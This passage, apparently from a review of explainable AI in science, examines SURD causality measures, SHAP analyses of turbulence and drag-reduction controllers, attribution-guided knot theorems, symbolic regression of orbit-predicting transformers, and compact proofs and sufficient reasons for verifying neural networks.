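Vinuesa and colleagues rely on a different method for finding causes in the world. Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán (2024), in *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components*, call it SURD. It measures how much the present values of some variables reduce uncertainty about the future value of another. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The total uncertainty *H* about the future value divides into

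$$H=\text{redundant}+\text{unique}+\text{synergistic}+\text{leak}$$

Redundant information is available from any one of several variables, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from several together. The leak is what remains uncertain when all the observed variables are known. Three systems with two inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, illustrate the terms:

| System | Bits from the first input alone | Bits from the second alone | Bits from both | SURD result |
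|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs are copies, and the output equals them | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit redundant |
| The inputs are independent, and the output equals the first | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit unique |
| The inputs are independent, and the output is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit synergistic |

The last system is exclusive-or. Knowing only one input leaves both outputs equally likely, so a method that examines inputs one at a time would miss their influence entirely. If noise flipped the output 11% of the time, half a bit would move from synergy to the leak.

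Martínez-Sánchez and colleagues compared SURD with four other methods on 17 systems, including predators and prey, turbulent flows and coupled equations. Only SURD's results were consistent with the known dependencies in all 17. It was also the only method that could handle two causes that carry the same information.

However, SURD measures information about the future, not the effect of an intervention. Its inventors present this as an advantage because the method can use existing data and doesn't disturb the system. Martínez-Sánchez and Lozano-Durán (2025) give the example of a pressure sensor in a follow-up paper, *Observational causality by states and interaction type for scientific discovery*. They count a low reading as causal if it makes rain tomorrow less uncertain, even though tampering with the sensor would not change the weather. By this definition, two sensors next to each other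 have redundant causality.

A small leak doesn't rule out this mistake. Suppose an unobserved coin toss determines both today's reading and tomorrow's outcome. The reading predicts the outcome perfectly, so the leak is zero, but changing the reading wouldn't change the outcome. A small leak therefore shows that the observed variables are enough for prediction, but not that there is no hidden common cause.

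SURD also can't identify which of two copied inputs a system uses, since it assigns the whole bit to both. The same ambiguity made Shapley values based on observed data divide the credit equally. When researchers have observed every relevant variable and the inputs vary independently, as in the exclusive-or system, information measures and interventions give consistent results. In a turbulent flow, where nearby regions move together, the results will probably differ.

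Vinuesa and colleagues suggest using SURD and SHAP together. Applying SURD to every point of a flow would take too much computation, so they would first compress the flow into a few latent variables, use SURD to find which of these drive the others, and then use SHAP to find the regions of the flow that correspond to each. SURD measures information about the variables' future, and SHAP gives attributions for the compressing network, but neither intervenes on the flow. The combination could suggest where to place an actuator, but engineers would have to operate it in a simulation or a wind tunnel to find out whether it works.

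### Do causal models resolve the trade-offs of trustworthy AI?

Binkyte and colleagues (May 2026) make a broader claim for causal knowledge. Developers want models to be accurate, fair, private, robust and explainable, but improving one of these often makes another worse. Binkyte and colleagues argue that this happens because each aim apart from accuracy requires the model to stay the same under a different kind of change. A fair model should behave the same when a protected attribute such as age changes. A private one should behave much the same whether or not a particular person's record was in the training data, and a robust one should work as well in a new hospital. But a model can improve its accuracy on the original data by using any predictive correlation, including those that these requirements forbid.

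Binkyte and colleagues argue that developers create unnecessary conflicts by imposing such requirements on every correlation at once. A causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, would let developers block only the objectionable causal routes. In the readmission data, age affects readmission through laboratory results, through the type of insurance, and directly. Binkyte and colleagues consider the first route medically legitimate and the other two unfair.

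Their evidence comes from reinterpreting earlier studies and from a single simulation with 6,000 artificial patients. A standard fairness penalty could not distinguish the routes, so it weakened the legitimate one too. This reduced accuracy, and the model came to rely more on the meaningless artefact. Adding noise to every input for privacy also reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still infer insurance type from the remaining correlations. The causal model, which used only the laboratory results and the hospital, scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability, while a model trained on many hospitals scored best on robustness.

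This illustrates the argument well but barely tests it. The explainability score was the share of variation in the predictions that came from laboratory results and the hospital, so a model using only those inputs was certain to score 100%. The fairness score measured sensitivity to insurance type, which was not an input to the causal model. The causal model was also the only one with the hospital as a direct input, which may account for some of its accuracy. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of explainability favours their model, and that they tried only one graph with one set of numbers.

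The simulation also gave the causal model the correct graph. Real developers would have to get the graph from experts, who may disagree, or infer it from data with methods that require assumptions. An incorrect graph can lead them to remove a useful input or keep a harmful one. For example, if older patients had worse laboratory results partly because they had received worse care, the "legitimate" route would carry some of the unfairness the model was supposed to exclude. Binkyte and colleagues suggest that a partial graph can be enough for some purposes, and the success of the model trained on many hospitals partly supports this.

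Even with a correct graph, developers would still have to judge which routes are fair. In the simulation, age and insurance type affect readmission, but the causal model ignores them because its designers judged it wrong to use them. Someone allocating follow-up visits might reasonably choose to include age, since leaving it out could deprive older patients of care they need. Binkyte and colleagues accept that some conflicts are about values, and that stronger privacy may always reduce usefulness to some extent. Their case for using causal models to find out *why* two aims conflict is convincing. Whether these models can resolve such conflicts in practice will depend mostly on how often developers can obtain a graph they have good reason to trust.

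## Scientific insight from trained models

Several research teams have drawn hypotheses about the world from opaque networks and then tested those hypotheses in other ways. One hypothesis led to a theorem. In another case, a network that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly yielded nonsensical formulas for gravity.

### Which parts of a turbulent flow matter

Turbulent flow along a wall looks chaotic, but it contains recurring patterns, which researchers call coherent structures. Streaks are long strips of unusually fast or slow fluid, and vortices are regions where the fluid rotates more than it shears. Q events are regions that transfer a lot of momentum towards or away from the wall. The usual criterion for a Q event is

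$$|uv| > 1.75\,u'v'$$

where *u* and *v* are the departures of the forward and vertical velocity from their averages at a point, and *u*′ and *v*′ are the typical sizes of those departures at that distance from the wall. If the typical sizes are 2 and 1, the product has to exceed 3.5, so a point with *u* = −3 and *v* = 1.5 qualifies. It belongs to an ejection, in which slow fluid moves away from the wall. In a sweep, fast fluid moves towards the wall.

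Each definition is based on a different physical effect. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (Camps-Valls et al., 2023) called it an open question which structures matter most for how the flow develops.

In *Identifying regions of importance in wall-bounded turbulence through explainable deep learning*, Cremades, Hoyas and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on snapshots of a simulated flow between two plates. It learned to predict the velocity throughout the channel a moment later with an error of about 2%. They then divided each snapshot into Q events and used SHAP to score how much each event affected the prediction error. Ejections received 75% of the total score and sweeps 22%, in line with earlier research. Per unit of volume, sweeps and ejections scored about the same, and the highest-scoring structures were not the ones that transferred the most momentum.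 This was new, because researchers had usually ranked the structures by momentum transfer.

Repeating the analysis with a new network, on measurements of a plate towed through a water tank, produced a similar pattern. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the simulation, but it could still be an artifact of SHAP, because both analyses used it.

In *Classically studied coherent structures only paint a partial picture of wall-bounded turbulence*, Cremades, Hoyas and Vinuesa (2025) then scored every point in two simulated channels and marked those with unusually high scores. Q events contained about 60% of the marked volume at the lower Reynolds number and about 50% at the higher one, where eddies span a wider range of sizes. Near the wall, streaks contained almost 90% of the marked volume. Vortices contained less than 20%. No classical definition matches the marked regions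 throughout the channel.

These percentages depend on the researchers' choices, such as the cut-off for a high score and the decision to explain errors in predicted velocity. The calculation also multiplies each point's score by the difference between its velocity and the average, so a point where the velocity equals the average scores zero whatever its role in the flow. The regions that have high SHAP scores but fall outside the classical definitions could be artefacts of such choices.

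Reverte-Badillo, Cremades and colleagues (2026), in *What explainable deep learning reveals about wall-bounded turbulence*, examined those regions using a quantity that they calculated from the flow alone, without the network. Conditional surprisal measures how unusual a change in velocity is, given the starting velocity:

$$S=-\log \tilde f(Y\mid X)$$

Here *X* is the forward velocity at a point, *Y* is the forward velocity a moment later where the flow has carried that fluid, and *f̃* is the estimated probability density of *Y* given *X*. If velocities took only discrete values, a change that happens half the time would have a surprisal of 0.69, and one that happens 1% of the time would have a surprisal of 4.6.

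The team compared points near the wall that had similar energy and were the same distance from the wall. Outside all the classical structures, SHAP was about 11 times as likely to mark a point with a surprising change as one with an unsurprising change at the lower Reynolds number, and about 5 times as likely at the higher one. Inside the classical structures, the factor was only about 1.3. The regions SHAP marks outside the classical structures therefore share a physical property: the velocity there is about to change in an unusual way. Surprisal was also high at the boundaries between fast and slow fluid, but most of that excess disappeared when the team compared boundaries with similar energy around them.

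None of this shows that the marked regions cause what happens next. The 2025 paper described SHAP values as measuring causal importance, but a year later the same three researchers and Reverte-Badillo wrote that such scores do not establish causal influence on the flow. Osawa and Jiménez tested causal influence in 2024 by disturbing regions of simulated channels. They found that sweeps were especially influential, which agrees with the SHAP results close to the wall.

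### Using the scores to reduce drag

If the marked regions help to sustain turbulence, weakening them should reduce drag. Beneitez, Cremades and colleagues (2025), in *Improving turbulence control through explainable deep learning*, tested this in a simulated channel with a grid of tiny jets in its wall. A single neural network controls all the jets, making each one blow or suck fluid according to the velocity just above it. The researchers trained this network by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. They rewarded one version for lowering friction at the wall and another for lowering the average size of the SHAP scores throughout the channel.

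The version trained on SHAP scores cut drag by 33.7%, compared with 31.9% for the version trained on friction, and used about half as much power. Without retraining, it also did slightly better at a higher Reynolds number. On a flat plate in an open stream, it cut drag by 32%, compared with only about 8% for the friction version.

The controller trained to lower SHAP scores reduced drag more than the one trained to reduce drag directly. Beneitez and colleagues suggest that the scores give a more useful training signal, because each jet receives only a little information about the flow. A controller could also lower the scores just by calming the flow in general, since they are proportional to departures from the average velocity. But general calming can't fully explain the result, because a version trained to weaken Q events weakened both Q events and streaks more than any other version,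 yet cut drag by only 26.9%.

Vinuesa and colleagues took this experiment to show that it is better to target the mechanisms responsible for drag than drag itself, because this deals with the root of the problem. Five months later, Tonti and Vinuesa (2026), in *Explainable deep reinforcement learning reveals energy-efficient control strategies for turbulent drag reduction*, gave a more cautious account. The SHAP scores had come from a network that predicts velocity, so they marked regions that help to predict velocity, which in general are not the regions most responsible for drag. Tonti and Vinuesa therefore trained new networks to predict friction and pressure at the wall, and used SHAP scores from those as the reward. They compared five controllers on the same 50 starting flows:

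| Controller | Drag reduction | Power used, as a share of the original drag | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule that opposes vertical motion | 23.0% | 0.15% | 22.9% |
| Trained to lower friction | 31.9% | 5.90% | 26.0% |
| Trained on SHAP scores for velocity | 33.2% | 3.02% | 30.2% |
| Trained on SHAP scores for friction | 34.1% | 2.76% | 31.4% |
| Trained on SHAP scores for friction and pressure | 34.4% | 0.43% | 34.0% |

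The four trained controllers differ little in drag reduction. The quoted uncertainties cover different starting flows but not repeated training, so retraining might change their ranking. The difference in power is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

The best controller acts mostly when the pressure at the wall is close to its average, a rule an engineer can understand. Blowing fluid out against high pressure takes energy in proportion to the pressure, so acting at other moments saves power. Nobody had built this timing into the reward. Tonti and Vinuesa say only that their results are consistent with this explanation, but an engineer could test it by writing the rule into a simple controller with no neural network. All these experiments were simulations with a jet at every grid point of the wall, and real jets would use more power than the calculation allows for.

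### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, and two loops are the same knot if one can be deformed into the other without cutting it. Mathematicians distinguish knots by invariants, quantities that stay the same under any such deformation. One is the signature, a whole number that comes from algebra. Others, such as volume, come from the geometry of the space around the knot. Almost no results connected the algebraic invariants to the geometric ones.

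Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, trained a network to predict a knot's signature from many of its geometric invariants. The network was accurate enough to suggest that the signature and the invariants were related. To find out which invariants mattered, they calculated how strongly the output responded to a small change in each input. The three numbers with the strongest effect describe two movements on a doughnut-shaped surface around the knot: the longitudinal translation λ, which goes once along the loop, and the meridional translation μ, which goes once around the string. A second network given only these three numbers was almost as accurate, so the other invariants added little.

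The attribution didn't show how the three numbers combine. The mathematicians worked that out themselves and defined a new quantity, the natural slope:

$$\mathrm{slope}(K)=\mathrm{Re}(\lambda/\mu)$$

Re means the real part of a complex number. If λ is 8 and μ is 1 + *i*, then λ/μ is 4 − 4*i* and the slope is 4. The slope is roughly twice the signature, so this knot's signature should be about 2.

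They first conjectured that the gap between the slope and twice the signature could never exceed a fixed multiple of the knot's volume plus a constant. Several large data sets supported the conjecture, but the mathematicians then constructed knots that break it. They went back to the attribution scores, took another of the high-scoring invariants, and proved that

$$|2\sigma(K)-\mathrm{slope}(K)|\le c\,\mathrm{vol}(K)\,\mathrm{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

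for some constant *c* and every hyperbolic knot, which is the kind that has this geometry. Here σ is the signature, vol the volume, and inj the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot has a very narrow part. An injectivity radius of 0.5 multiplies the limit by 8, and one of 0.1 multiplies it by 1,000, so the theorem is most informative for knots without such narrow parts. Most knots are of this kind, even those with a large volume.

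The proof doesn't depend on the network. If the attribution had been unfaithful, the mathematicians might have wasted some time on the wrong invariants, but they could not have proved a false theorem. They needed a proof because tests on data were not enough, as the first conjecture had passed all of them before they found the exceptions.

The same team used attribution on a problem about permutations, the ways of reordering a list. A conjecture then 40 years old states that a certain polynomial for two permutations can be calculated from an unlabelled graph of the steps between them. A network learned to predict the polynomial from the graph. The parts of the graph that mattered most to its predictions contained unusually many swaps involving the first or last item in the list, although the input did not identify which swap each edge stood for. This led the mathematicians to a way of splitting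 the graph into two simpler pieces, and they proved a formula for calculating the polynomial from those pieces. Their proof applies to one particular split, which depends on the labels. If the formula holds for every split of this type, the conjecture is true. They checked this by computer for about three million graphs and a sample of larger ones, which is strong evidence but, as the knot example showed, not a proof.

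### Chess concepts that people can learn

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from AlphaZero that appear to go beyond what chess players already know. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrate each concept, and all four became better at solving positions of this kind.

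This is a different type of check because it tests whether people can use what the researchers extracted. It also provides some evidence for the optimism Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe, since experts lacked these machine concepts but could learn them. Four players are a small sample, though, and practice alone can raise scores on chess puzzles. A comparison with grandmasters who had spent the same time on ordinary positions would show how much the concepts contributed. Testing whether the players win more games would be better still.

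### From a network to an equation

Attribution can identify which quantities matter, but someone still has to find the formula that connects them. Symbolic regression automates this step by searching for a short formula that fits the data. One approach, genetic programming, builds formulas from simple operations, combines and alters them, and keeps those that are accurate for their length. Another, SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics; Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2016), selects terms from a list the analyst writes beforehand.

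Take the pendulum that Vinuesa and colleagues use as an illustration, and suppose their compressing network, an autoencoder, has reduced the video to the angle θ and its rate of change ω. The analyst lists some candidate terms, such as 1, θ, ω, θ², θω and sin θ, and calculates their values at every moment of the video. SINDy then looks for the coefficients Ξ that solve

$$\min_{\Xi}\ \|\dot X-\Theta(X)\,\Xi\|_2^2+\lambda\|\Xi\|_0$$

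where *Ẋ* contains the measured rates of change of θ and ω, Θ(*X*) contains the values of the candidate terms, and ‖Ξ‖₀ is the number of coefficients that are not zero. The first part is the squared error, and λ is the price of each term. A term survives only if dropping it would increase the squared error by more than λ. Trying every combination would take too long, so analysts usually fit all the terms, set the small coefficients to zero, and refit until nothing changes.

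For a frictionless pendulum one metre long, the result should be

$$\dot\theta=\omega,\qquad \dot\omega=-9.8\,\sin\theta$$

Anyone can check this without the network by filming a pendulum two metres long, for which the coefficient should be −4.9.

The result depends heavily on the list of terms. If the analyst leaves out sin θ and includes powers of θ, a video of small swings will give something close to −9.8θ + 1.63θ³. At an angle of half a radian, or about 29 degrees, this polynomial and the sine formula both give an acceleration of −4.70. When the pendulum points straight up, the true acceleration is zero, but the polynomial gives about 20. Tests on small swings would not reveal how wrong the polynomial is for large ones.

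The simplicity of the equation also depends on the choice of coordinates. Researchers can train the autoencoder and the equation together, penalising coordinates whose equations need many terms. This would discourage a pair such as the angle and the cube of its rate of change, but it does not always favour the angle. In small swings, the pendulum's energy and its position in the cycle have even simpler equations, because the energy stays constant and the position advances at a steady rate.

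The analyst therefore decides in advance how many coordinates to allow, which terms to consider, and how heavily to penalize each term. This is often reasonable, because physicists know a lot about what equations look like. According to Vinuesa and colleagues, analysts can also require energy to be conserved, or include spatial derivatives among the candidate terms to find equations for fluids and plasmas. They say these methods have already produced new physical models, although the versions for spatial equations are sensitive to noise.

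Researchers can also apply symbolic regression to one part of a trained network. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a graph network trained on orbits. Such a network calculates an interaction for each pair of bodies, so researchers can look for a formula for the interaction alone. Lemos and colleagues had built in Newton's laws of motion, which relate force to acceleration, so the network only had to learn how the force depends on the bodies.

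### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network without this help would arrive at Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. For a single step, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

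They then studied how the transformer adapted to new tasks. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine everything else about their motion. Someone who thinks in those terms should need only a few examples to learn a new quantity that depends on them. The researchers made 100 small data sets of such quantities and trained a separate copy of the transformer on each. The copies often gave similar answers for solar systems in very different states, and different answers for systems in similar states.

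Force was the most revealing quantity. The researchers trained the transformer further on examples of the force between a planet and its sun, and used symbolic regression to find the formula that best described its predictions on new cases. The right answer is

$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was

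$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which implies that gravity is equally strong at any distance. Three of the five formulas leave out distance altogether.

The search was not at fault. It allowed formulas of up to 20 symbols, built from addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, exponentials and inverses, which is more than enough to express Newton's law. The researchers also gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that averages the two most similar examples. The same search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

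Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions are poor, it will fit their errors. We therefore can't conclude that the transformer contains five strange laws of gravity. The experiment shows that training on orbits did not prepare the transformer to predict forces in a Newtonian way, but it does not show how the transformer predicts orbits.

Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had pieces in the wrong places but still allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. This is a clue to what such networks learn, because the original training only required them to predict legal moves, and boards with the same legal moves are interchangeable for that purpose.

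Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated what the orbit transformer had lacked. One problem was that Vafa and colleagues had given it each coordinate as one of 7,000 numbered bins, and it began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, the best linear prediction of position from its internal codes for the bins had an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents position this poorly can hardly calculate distances, let alone forces.

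Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers exact coordinates instead, and added noise during training to make them more robust. This improved the predictions, but Newton's law did not appear until they also shortened the transformer's memory. They tried to read both the force on the planet and the dimensions of its elliptical orbit from the transformer's activations. Johannes Kepler had used those dimensions to describe orbits before Newton explained them.

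| Past positions available to the transformer | Accuracy of reading the force (R²) | Accuracy of reading the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When the transformer is given many past positions, it seems to fit an ellipse to the planet's path and continue along it, but with only two positions it seems to calculate the force and use it to work out the next step. The version given many positions predicts orbits more accurately because its fit is less sensitive to noise, so choosing between the two by accuracy would favor the one whose method is less like Newton's.

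Predictive accuracy is poor evidence of a particular mechanism when another mechanism predicts equally well or better. Telling them apart requires a case where their predictions differ. Suppose a collision suddenly changes a planet's speed. Two positions recorded after the collision are enough to calculate the new path from the force, but an ellipse fitted to the last 100 positions would still be based mostly on the old orbit.

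There are two reasons for caution about Liu and colleagues' interpretation. They read the force from the activations without showing that the transformer uses it. Their task was also easier than the original, with one planet and a sun whose mass never changed, so the force depended only on the planet's position.

### What separated the successes from the failure

The successes depended more on whether the researchers asked about something the network had needed for its training than on how accurately it predicted. The knot network had learned to predict the signature, and the mathematicians asked which invariants it used to do so. The orbit transformer was more accurate than the turbulence networks, but Vafa and colleagues asked about forces, which it did not need. The drag experiments had a milder version of the same problem, and Tonti and Vinuesa dealt with it by training networks to predict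 friction and pressure.

In the successful cases, people also supplied much of the structure. The mathematicians invented the natural slope, and Lemos and colleagues built in the laws of motion. Liu and colleagues tried a memory of two positions because they already knew that Newton's equation needs only two. Both orbit successes were rediscoveries, so the researchers could keep adjusting the network until the known answer appeared. These results show that a network can represent a law of nature, but someone looking for an *unknown* law would not know when to stop. The knot theorem is better evidence that people can learn something new from a trained network.

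Finally, the successful teams could check whether they were wrong without relying on the network. This kind of evidence is what Sullivan means by a link between a model and the world. The evidence was strongest for the knots, where it was a proof, weaker for drag, which was measured in a simulation, and weakest for the extra regions of turbulence, where it was a statistical association. Vafa and colleagues had an equally good check because they knew the true law, and the transformer failed it.

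A law of gravity should not change from one sample of solar systems to the next. Theirs changed every time, so they would have had reason to doubt it even without knowing the law. Researchers who extract a formula in a field where nobody knows the answer can make the same comparison, and they have good reason to reject a formula that differs between samples. Agreement would not prove the formula right, since the polynomial for the pendulum would come out much the same in every video of small swings.

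## Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Comparing formulas across samples can expose a bad explanation, but it promises nothing about inputs that nobody has tried. A guarantee does make such a promise, and backs it with a proof or a known chance of error. For the drag network it could take one of three forms:

- A proof over all inputs would cover every car that fits a stated description. It might establish that the network gets the direction of a drag change right for at least 95% of them.
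- A proof around one input would cover a single saloon and its near variants. It might establish that the estimate moves by less than 0.001 whatever happens to the mirrors.
- A statistical bound would cover cars drawn from a stated source. It might establish, with 95% confidence, that an explanation predicts the network's response for at least 90% of them.

### Proving accuracy from a mechanism

Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it performs well without running it on every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on very small transformers with one attention head and few other components. Each network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to return the largest.

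There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, so a computer can try them all. The researchers trained 151 networks from different random starts, and on average these got 99.92% of the sequences right. Trying every sequence proves a network's exact accuracy, but it soon becomes impossible as the sequences get longer. With ten numbers, there would be more than a billion billion sequences.

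The networks find the largest number by attending to it and copying it. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. For the sequence 9, 12, 10, 11, the attention head gives about 71% of its attention to 12, 21% to 11, 6% to 10 and 2% to 9. It copies the numbers in those proportions, so 12 gets the highest score.

To turn this into a proof, Gross and colleagues wrote computations that take a network's parameters and return a percentage. They proved for each computation that, given any network of this design, the percentage never exceeds that network's true accuracy. Running the computation on a network therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. They measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic steps in the computation.

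Understanding the network shortens the computation. Because attention averages what it copies, a network that is right on (5, 5, 40, 17), (9, 9, 40, 17) and a few similar sequences must also be right on (5, 9, 40, 17). The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. An even shorter proof uses the fact that the network attends more to larger numbers. If the largest number is 40, this proof assumes that the most harmful of the numbers far below 40 is present, instead of checking each of them separately. As a result, it counts some correct answers as wrong.

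| Proof | Arithmetic steps | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also assume the worst about small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with cruder handling of sums | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The last column shows how many values someone would still have to look up to describe the network fully, even if the explanation's assumptions were all true. With no explanation, they would have to look up 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million sequences, or about a billion values.

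Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. In general, the shorter proofs left less unexplained and gave looser bounds. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter when the explanation fitted the network better. For example, some proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number. These proofs could guarantee more accuracy for networks where that assumption was closer to the truth.

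But a loose bound can also come from a clumsy proof. The proofs in the bottom two rows of the table use the same knowledge of the network and differ only in how they handle sums. For example, the sum *y* + (−*y*) is always 0, but a proof that minimizes each term separately, for *y* between 0 and 63, gets a lower bound of 0 − 63 = −63. Gross and colleagues avoided much of this looseness by moving the shared part of one term into the other before minimizing, which doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

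### What the explanation leaves out

Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. A compact proof can't fail this way, because it assumes that everything the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. If the explanation is wrong, the bound still holds, though it may be useless.

A proof that assumes the worst about errors gives a weaker guarantee. In the networks that Gross and colleagues studied, the product of four matrices determines attention. When they simplified the product as a whole, the error was small. When they simplified the matrices one by one and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound became orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Such errors mostly cancel in practice, but a proof can't rely on this without a short explanation of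 why they cancel, and the researchers suspect that often there isn't one.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how the problem grows with depth. It tries to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of many layers with one shared list of features. At each layer *l*, the error ε obeys

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + r_l$$

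where *K* is the most by which the layer can magnify an existing error and *r* is the new error that the simplified description adds. If *K* is 2 and *r* is 0.01 at every layer, the bound reaches 10.23 after ten layers, even if the actual error stays tiny.

Part of *r* arises because several features act on the same neuron, but the simplified description keeps only the strongest. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for about 30% of the total on average. Training the crosscoder to favour one feature per neuron raised this to 60%, and it still reconstructed the activations almost as well. The method gives useful bounds for single layers but not yet for a whole model.

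### Using proofs to compare explanations

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations, because more accurate explanations give tighter bounds and simpler ones give shorter proofs. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, had already used such proofs to settle a disagreement.

Wu and colleagues study networks that receive two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and must return the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both. Two earlier teams had proposed different algorithms to explain such networks. One of them, Stander and colleagues, observed that individual neurons respond the same way to every rearrangement within certain families. Wu and colleagues found additional structure in how the neurons combine. This structure implies that an idealised version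 of the network scores each possible answer only by how it differs from the correct one. If the idealised network gives the right answer for one pair of rearrangements, it does so for all 14,400, so a single run can check it.

The real network does not match the ideal one exactly, so the proof also has to bound the difference between them. Suppose the ideal network scores the right answer 5 points above any other, and this lead changes by at most 3 points in the real network. The real network then still scores the right answer at least 2 points above any other.

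Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Their proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. For about half, it guaranteed nothing. When they inspected those failures, they found that many of the networks lacked the structure they had described, which revealed gaps in their explanation. A proof based on Stander and colleagues' account gave a lower bound of 0% accuracy for every network.

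Compact proofs are harder to satisfy by accident than swaps and other interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which Stander's account could not be true, and the results still supported the account. Compact proofs also penalise complexity, which interchange intervention accuracy does not. An alignment map that works like a lookup table would make the proof as long as trying every input. But Wu and colleagues don't treat the 0% as a refutation. Stander's observations about single neurons were correct, and a cleverer proof might have made better use of them.

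A global proof still covers only the inputs its authors define. Gross and colleagues' networks copy numbers dependably only above about 6. About one in 7,000 sequences consists entirely of numbers from 0 to 6, so a network could get all of them wrong and still be more than 99.9% accurate. The guarantee would be of little use to anyone who mostly entered small numbers.

The proof also needs an exact definition of the right answer. That is easy to give for the largest of four numbers, but nobody has a formula for the drag of an arbitrary car. So an engineer might be able to prove facts about the network's estimates over a class of cars, but not that the estimates are correct.

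### Sufficient reasons

Proofs become more practical when they concern the neighbourhood of one input. A sufficient reason is a set of input features that fixes the output whatever the other features do. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, define it for a classifier *f* and an input **x**. The set *S* is sufficient if

$$f(\mathbf{x}_S;\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_{\bar S}) = f(\mathbf{x})\quad\text{for every } \tilde{\mathbf{x}} \text{ within a distance } \epsilon \text{ of } \mathbf{x}$$

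The features in *S* keep their values from **x**, and the rest take theirs from **x̃**. For a network that returns a number, such as a drag estimate, the two outputs need only agree within a stated tolerance.

Take a tiny network that sorts cars into low and high drag from three features, each on a scale from 0 to 1: mirror size *m*, tail length *t* and window slope *w*. It computes

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2t+w+m-1),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(t+m-1),\qquad s=h_1-2h_2-0.25$$

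and answers "low drag" if *s* is positive. For a car with *m* = 0, *t* = 1 and *w* = 1, *s* is 1.75. To find a sufficient reason, a program starts with all three features fixed and tries to release them one at a time:

| Features free to vary | Lowest possible *s* | Where it occurs | Still "low drag"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* | 0.75 | *m* = 1 | Yes |
| *m* and *t* | −0.25 | *m* = 0, *t* = 0 | No |
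| *m* and *w* | −0.25 | *m* = 1, *w* = 0 | No |

Tail length and window slope are therefore a sufficient reason for this answer, and neither can be left out.

The solver can't try every value of *m*, because there are infinitely many, so it calculates with ranges. When *m* runs from 0 to 1, *h*₁ runs from 2 to 3 and *h*₂ from 0 to 1. Combining the lowest *h*₁ with the highest *h*₂ gives *s* ≥ 2 − 2 − 0.25 = −0.25, which doesn't show whether *s* is always positive. That combination never occurs, because *h*₁ is lowest when *m* is 0 and *h*₂ is highest when *m* is 1. The solver therefore splits the range in two. For *m* from 0 to 0.5 it finds *s* ≥ 0.75, and for *m* from 0.5 to 1 it finds *s* ≥ 0.25. Since *s* is positive in both halves, the proof is complete.

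Solvers can also split the problem into cases by whether each ReLU is on or off, but *n* ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ cases. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Finding a sufficient reason with no unnecessary features also requires a separate proof attempt for each feature.

Bassan and colleagues save time by merging neurons that behave alike. They track the error this introduces, so any set that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the smaller network is too crude to show whether a set is sufficient, they split some of the merged neurons again. On average, finding an explanation took about two minutes for an image of a handwritten digit and nearly three hours for a traffic sign, roughly half the time it took with the original networks.

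Faster methods estimate sufficiency by sampling, which the proofs show is unreliable. Only 25% of the sets returned by Anchors, a popular sampling method, were sufficient for the digits, 17% for the traffic signs and 3% for a set of small photographs.

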